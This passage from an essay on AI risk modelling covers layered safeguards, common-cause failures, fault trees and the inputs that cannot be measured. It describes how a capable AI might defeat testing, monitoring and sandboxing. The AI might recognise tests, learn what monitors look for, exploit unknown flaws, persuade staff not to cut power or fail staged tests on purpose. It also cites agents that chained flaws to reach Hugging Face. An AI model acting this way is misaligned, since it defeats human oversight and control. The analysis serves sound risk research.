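A forecaster can get the right answer by multiplying if each probability takes the earlier failures into account. The first safeguard fails 10% of the time. When it has failed, the common cause is quite likely to be present, so the second fails 53% of the time. When both have failed, the third fails 95% of the time. The product is again about 5%. Using 10% at every stage would be the first mistake on Yudkowsky's list.

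The psychologist James Reason compared layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese in *Human Error: Models and Management* (2000). Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up. Some holes come from what people do at the time, such as a nurse misreading a label. Others come from earlier decisions by managers and designers, such as a hospital's choice to employ too few staff. One such decision can open holes in several slices at once, so Reason's model allows for common causes.

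Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg applied the idea to human extinction in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Their three layers are preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that some people survive. Extinction requires all three to fail, so halving the failure rate of any one halves the risk if the other two rates stay the same. They generally recommend investing in all three. They also discuss underlying risk factors, which weaken the layers but don't threaten extinction themselves. A great-power war, for example, could make a pandemic harder to prevent, contain and survive.

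A capable AI could be an unusual common cause because it might try to defeat the safeguards. Carlsmith contrasts it with nuclear contamination, which is difficult to clean up but doesn't try to spread. Nothing searches for the holes in the slices in Reason's model, but an AI might, as OpenAI's agents did when they combined several flaws to reach Hugging Face. Suppose a company tests its AI for dangerous behaviour, monitors it with a second AI and keeps it in a sandbox. An AI that recognised the test, knew what the monitor looks for and could find unknown software flaws might get past all three.

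Let *q* be the chance that an AI both wants to defeat the safeguards and is able to defeat them all. The overall risk can't fall below *q*, no matter how many safeguards of the same kind the company adds. When other failures are rare, the risk is roughly *q*, and the conjunctive model reduces to a single-driver one. The company can lower *q* by making the AI less likely to want to break out, by limiting its ability, or by adding a safeguard that takes a different skill to defeat. A monitor trained by another company might help a little. Letting staff cut the data centre's power by hand would probably help more, though the AI might still persuade them not to.

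Dependence between safeguards can also help the defenders. If a breach of the first safeguard sets off an alarm, and staff then strengthen the other two so that each fails only 2% of the time, all three fail in 0.004% of cases, far less often than if they failed independently. This requires staff to notice the first failure and act before the AI reaches the next safeguard.

### Fault trees

Engineers have long used fault trees to combine "and" and "or" in one model. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works down through the events that could cause it, which are joined by gates. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if everything below it has failed, while an OR gate does so if anything below it has. The nuclear industry developed the method, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). An event tree works forward from a first mishap, such as a loss of coolant, through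 the success or failure of each safety system. Carlsmith's premises resemble one branch of an event tree.

Analysts use a fault tree to find minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures just sufficient to cause the disaster. Each resembles a package in Mackie's account of the house fire. If a cut set has only one member, that failure is a single driver.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it can dominate the world. Six conditions sit under AND gates near the top:

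catastrophe ↔ *T* ∧ *S* ∧ *C* ∧ *H* ∧ *G* ∧ *N*

*T* means that superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, *S* that people build an AI that can start this process, and *C* that containment fails. *H* means that human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, *G* that the AI does not develop safe goals on its own, and *N* that nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Lower in the tree, an OR gate covers three ways people could build the first self-improving AI: with a new design, by copying a human brain in software, or in some other way. If each route had an independent 20% chance, *S* would have a probability of 49%. Copying a brain has its own AND gate because it requires scanning the brain, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model. Adding a condition under an AND gate can only lower the estimate, and adding a route under an OR gate can only raise it,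 so the level of detail in each part of a tree can bias the result unless the analyst revises the other numbers to match.

Barrett and Baum did not always know whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate. For example, safety might require precautions both before the AI starts improving itself and while it does so, or either set might be enough. They marked such junctions "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. Suppose each set of precautions has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the other. If either set is enough, safety fails only when both fail (an AND gate), which has a 9% chance. If both sets are needed, safety fails when at least one fails (an OR gate), which has a 51% chance. Someone who thought the two gates equally likely would report the average, 30%, which doesn't show whether one set of precautions would be enough, the question that matters most to a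 developer.

Even their account of containment is ambiguous. They first write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail "or" if people can't contain the resulting superintelligence, but then restate this as requiring both failures. The difference could change a calculated risk severalfold. The second reading makes more sense, since an AI that never becomes superintelligent would lack the abilities it needs to escape.

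Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in their tree because they considered many of them too uncertain. They thought the tree could still help people see which events to watch for and where a precaution might work. They also drew arrows from each precaution to the failures it might prevent. One precaution, encouraging safety research, affects 30 points in the tree. A calculation that treated those points as independent would leave out the possibility that the same research improves or weakens all of them together.

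Precautions can also shift risk from one branch to another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting access to the best AI models, which might reduce the danger from careless or malicious users but could help a few people concentrate power. Suppose the two dangers are independent and each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of 19%. If the restriction cuts the first to 5% but raises the second to 15%, the total rises slightly to 19.25%, though an analyst who looked only at the first danger would report that the risk had halved.

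### The inputs nobody can measure

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, current analyses of catastrophic AI risk are difficult to use for choosing between precautions or deciding how much risk to accept. Several of the most important inputs are not based on any data, so better arithmetic would not fix the problem.

Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns what happens after power-seeking AI has caused over $1 trillion of damage. This has never happened, so there is no record of how often societies recover from it. His third premise depends on how AI systems will behave in situations that developers can't safely create, such as a real chance to seize power. Soares's estimate depends on how competent governments and companies will be in a crisis they have never faced. Past crises offer some guidance, but people can reasonably disagree about which ones are relevant.

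Forecasters also don't know how many future projects there will be or how similar. They need to know both to turn a 5% risk per project into a total, and they have to decide what counts as a separate project when several companies build on the same model.

Dependence between safeguards can be partly measured. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and a company stages 1,000 attempts to get past them. The company would expect all three to fail on the same attempt about once if they were independent, and about 50 times under the common cause described above. A few hundred attempts would usually be enough to tell these cases apart, but the results would apply only to the AI systems and attacks tested. A more capable system might defeat all three safeguards for a reason the attempts didn't reveal, and if it could recognise the test, it might deliberately fail to get past them.
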